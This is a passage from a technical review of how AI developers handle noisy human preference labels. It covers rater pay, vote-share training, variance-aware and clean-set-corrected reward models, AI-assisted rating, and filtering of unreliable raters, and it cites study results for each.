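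Another option is to pay raters for good work. *How Humans Help LLMs* analyses this for a developer who can check only some of each rater's labels. As the number of checks grows, pay that rises in proportion to measured quality approaches the ideal scheme faster than a single bonus for passing a threshold. Going from 100 checks to 1,000 cuts the shortfall from the ideal to roughly a tenth of its earlier size with proportional pay, and to roughly a quarter with the bonus.

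But paying raters more can only increase their effort, and a careful rater who has never studied number theory is still guessing. Bonuses don't always increase effort, either. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggested emissions figures against tables from company reports, and found that bonuses had no consistent effect on performance.

### Ties and vote shares

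Letting raters call a tie keeps forced guesses out of the training data, but it doesn't help with contested comparisons, where most raters have a firm preference. For those, the developer can train on the share of votes each response received.

If four of five raters choose A, the developer weights the penalty for "A won" by 0.8 and the penalty for "B won" by 0.2. The total penalty is lowest when A's score leads by 1.39 points, so the gap stops growing there. A 3–2 split gives a lead of 0.41, and an even split gives none. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on distributions like these because they estimate the true probabilities much better than any single vote.

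Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between scores. The model therefore gives a gap of zero both to the showerhead answers, which are nearly identical, and to the answers about disciplining a pet, which divide people sharply.

Fang and colleagues' alternative gives each response a mean score and a spread. Votes alone can't determine both, because doubling every mean and every spread leaves the predicted choices unchanged. They therefore add rough labels that record whether a response clears a low bar and a high bar. If a response has an 84% chance of clearing a bar at 0 and a 50% chance of clearing one at 1, its mean and spread must both be 1.

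Fang and colleagues report better results than other reward models on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. However, the rough labels came from other reward models and AI judges, which may be biased by the same surface cues as people.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) predicts a whole distribution of scores. The predicted distribution had several peaks more often when human raters disagreed more, as we would expect if raters fall into groups with different preferences.

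Another approach gives divided votes less influence. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) multiplies the score difference in DPO by 2p − 1, where p is the winner's share of the vote. The multiplier is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.6 for 4–1, 0.2 for 3–2 and 0 for an even split. This is reasonable when the two responses are nearly equal, but it removes every evenly split pair from training. The method beat ordinary DPO in the paper's experiments, but an AI model simulated the vote shares, so the results are only indirect evidence about human votes.

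Vote shares don't replace the tests against chance. Five raters tossing coins would split 4–1 or 5–0 on 37.5% of comparisons, and a reward model trained on those shares would learn those splits as clear preferences.

### Tools and AI help

Raters who lack expertise may do better with a search engine or an AI assistant. The most detailed evidence comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, who cleaned up a collection of 40 million public preference pairs. They compared several ways of labelling pairs by how often the results matched their gold labels:

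| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models and people | 87% | 77% |
| AI models and people, with similar gold-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

Adding AI models to human judgement raised agreement by six points on objective pairs but only one point on subjective pairs. The comparison is biased in favour of AI help, because the people who made the gold labels had also used search engines and AI models. In the last row, the examples also came from the gold set, so the AI models could copy those people's habits as well as their knowledge. The AI models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better alone.

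A second experiment tested the labels by training on them instead of comparing them with the gold labels. Liu and colleagues started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks, then added pairs to its training data that people had checked in one of three ways. The score rose by 0.4 points when the raters saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 when they also saw a description of the task and the qualities to look for, and by 3.2 when they could use search engines and AI models under a strict protocol.

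The three sets of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked them, so the gain of 0.4 may be due to chance. The gain of 3.2 is much less likely to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues estimate that each checked pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

The danger of AI help is that it can give every rater the same errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from an AI model, with reasons. In the other, a model split the task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. The table shows how often a majority of three raters was right:

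| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers, all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Candidate answers, where the AI was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Divided task, all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Divided task, where the AI was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but raters corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. Shi and colleagues did not design this as a causal test, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the drop.

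Other studies found similar results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), AI help raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, which was not statistically significant. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), when the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters.

Raters who accept the same wrong AI suggestion agree with each other, so AI help can raise agreement without improving accuracy. Beck and colleagues warn that studies of AI-suggested labels often measure quality by agreement and may therefore overestimate it. In their own experiment, people accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged.

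Developers can reduce the problem by recording each rater's choice before showing any AI help, and by testing assisted raters on gold-labelled comparisons that the AI gets wrong. They can also collect human and AI judgements separately, then combine them. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided people were right and the AI was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. Picking the correct answer whenever either source had it would have raised accuracy from the AI's 65.3% to 78.0%. But the automatic methods they tried for choosing between the two did slightly worse, on average, than the better source alone.

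### A small clean set

A developer who can afford only a few good labels can use them to correct the rest. Robust DPO, described earlier, assumes a single flip rate for the whole dataset, although the rate is probably much higher for hard comparisons than for easy ones. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) estimates a separate rate for each example, using a clean set of 5% of the data.

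CleanRM first trains a small model to predict, from the text, how likely a good response is to be labeled "bad" and a bad response to be labeled "good". It uses these rates to correct the noisy labels, then adjusts the rates until the corrected labels match the clean labels on similar texts. Finally, it trains the reward model with a penalty much like robust DPO's, but uses each example's own rates.

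The table gives R², the share of the variation in the clean test labels that the reward model explains. A model that always predicts the average label scores 0, and a worse model scores below 0.

| Dataset | No correction | One rate for all examples | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.100 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.423 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.689 | 0.803 |

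Estimating separate rates clearly helped, and CleanRM beat the strongest rival method on all three datasets, by 0.013 to 0.052. When Pan and colleagues used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.794 for safety on HarmBench with CleanRM, compared with 0.665 without correction.

But Pan and colleagues simulated the noise by flipping labels at rates derived from another reward model's predictions, and these flips may be very different from the mistakes people make when a confident tone misleads them. They used labels on single responses and left pairs for future work. The clean set must also include hard comparisons, where clean labels are most expensive.

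### Keeping or discarding weak labels

The case for keeping weak labels is that random errors mostly cancel out in training, so a reward model can still learn something from labels that are 55% or 60% accurate. Discarding labels because raters disagree also removes minority views and leaves mostly comparisons where raters respond strongly to the same cue.

Labels on hard comparisons may be worth discarding because their errors often lean one way, in which case more data makes the model more confident in the wrong rule. Labels that are pure noise also cost money to collect and can hide the signal in better labels. Liu and colleagues discarded pairs when a rater couldn't determine the better response. In their early experiments, for which they give no figures, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn spurious cues such as text format.

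They also found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to their starting data barely improved the reward model. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times larger. AI models had written most of the responses in these pairs and many of the labels, so this is only indirect evidence about weak human labels.

Training only on easier pairs avoids the noise, but the reward model will still score hard pairs, using whatever it learned from the easy ones. If longer answers usually win on easy questions, it may prefer longer answers on hard questions too. A developer who drops the hard labels therefore still needs hard comparisons with gold labels to test the model.

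A developer could instead remove unreliable raters. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or down-weighting non-attitudes, but say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting inconsistent raters improves the reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a questionnaire is unlikely to identify these raters in advance.

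In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (July 2026), Huang, Zong and colleagues estimate each pair's likely winner and each rater's reliability together, updating each estimate from the other until both stop changing. They drop pairs that come out as ties and give less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagree. With their method, 29% of pairs on MultiPref and 32% on HelpSteer2 were ties, compared with about 12% under simple vote averaging.

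They tested this with two language models, three training methods and both datasets. Scores rose in 32 of 36 comparisons, 15 of them significantly, and the other four fell by at most 1.1 points. The biggest gains came with SimPO, a training method that had performed very badly on HelpSteer2 without the weighting. With ordinary DPO on HelpSteer2, Llama-3-8B scored lower on all three measures than before preference training, and the weighting raised only one of them above that starting point. Simply removing the pairs that raters were least confident about helped on two measures and hurt on the third.

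These results support some filtering, but they don't settle the question about inconsistent raters. Huang and colleagues judge reliability from the pattern of agreement between raters, without repeated comparisons. Their method would probably rate the accountant in the tax example as less reliable than Ana and Ben, who both picked the longer answer every time. HelpSteer2 also doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each label's position in the record as a separate rater. It is unclear what "reliability" measures in that case.

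A developer can test whether its labels on hard comparisons help by training three reward models: one on all the labels, one without the hard labels, and one with the hard labels shuffled. It can then test each model on new hard comparisons with gold labels, repeating the process over several training runs. If the model trained on all the labels does no better than the one with shuffled labels, there is no evidence that the hard labels helped. If it does worse than the model trained without the hard labels, they probably did harm.
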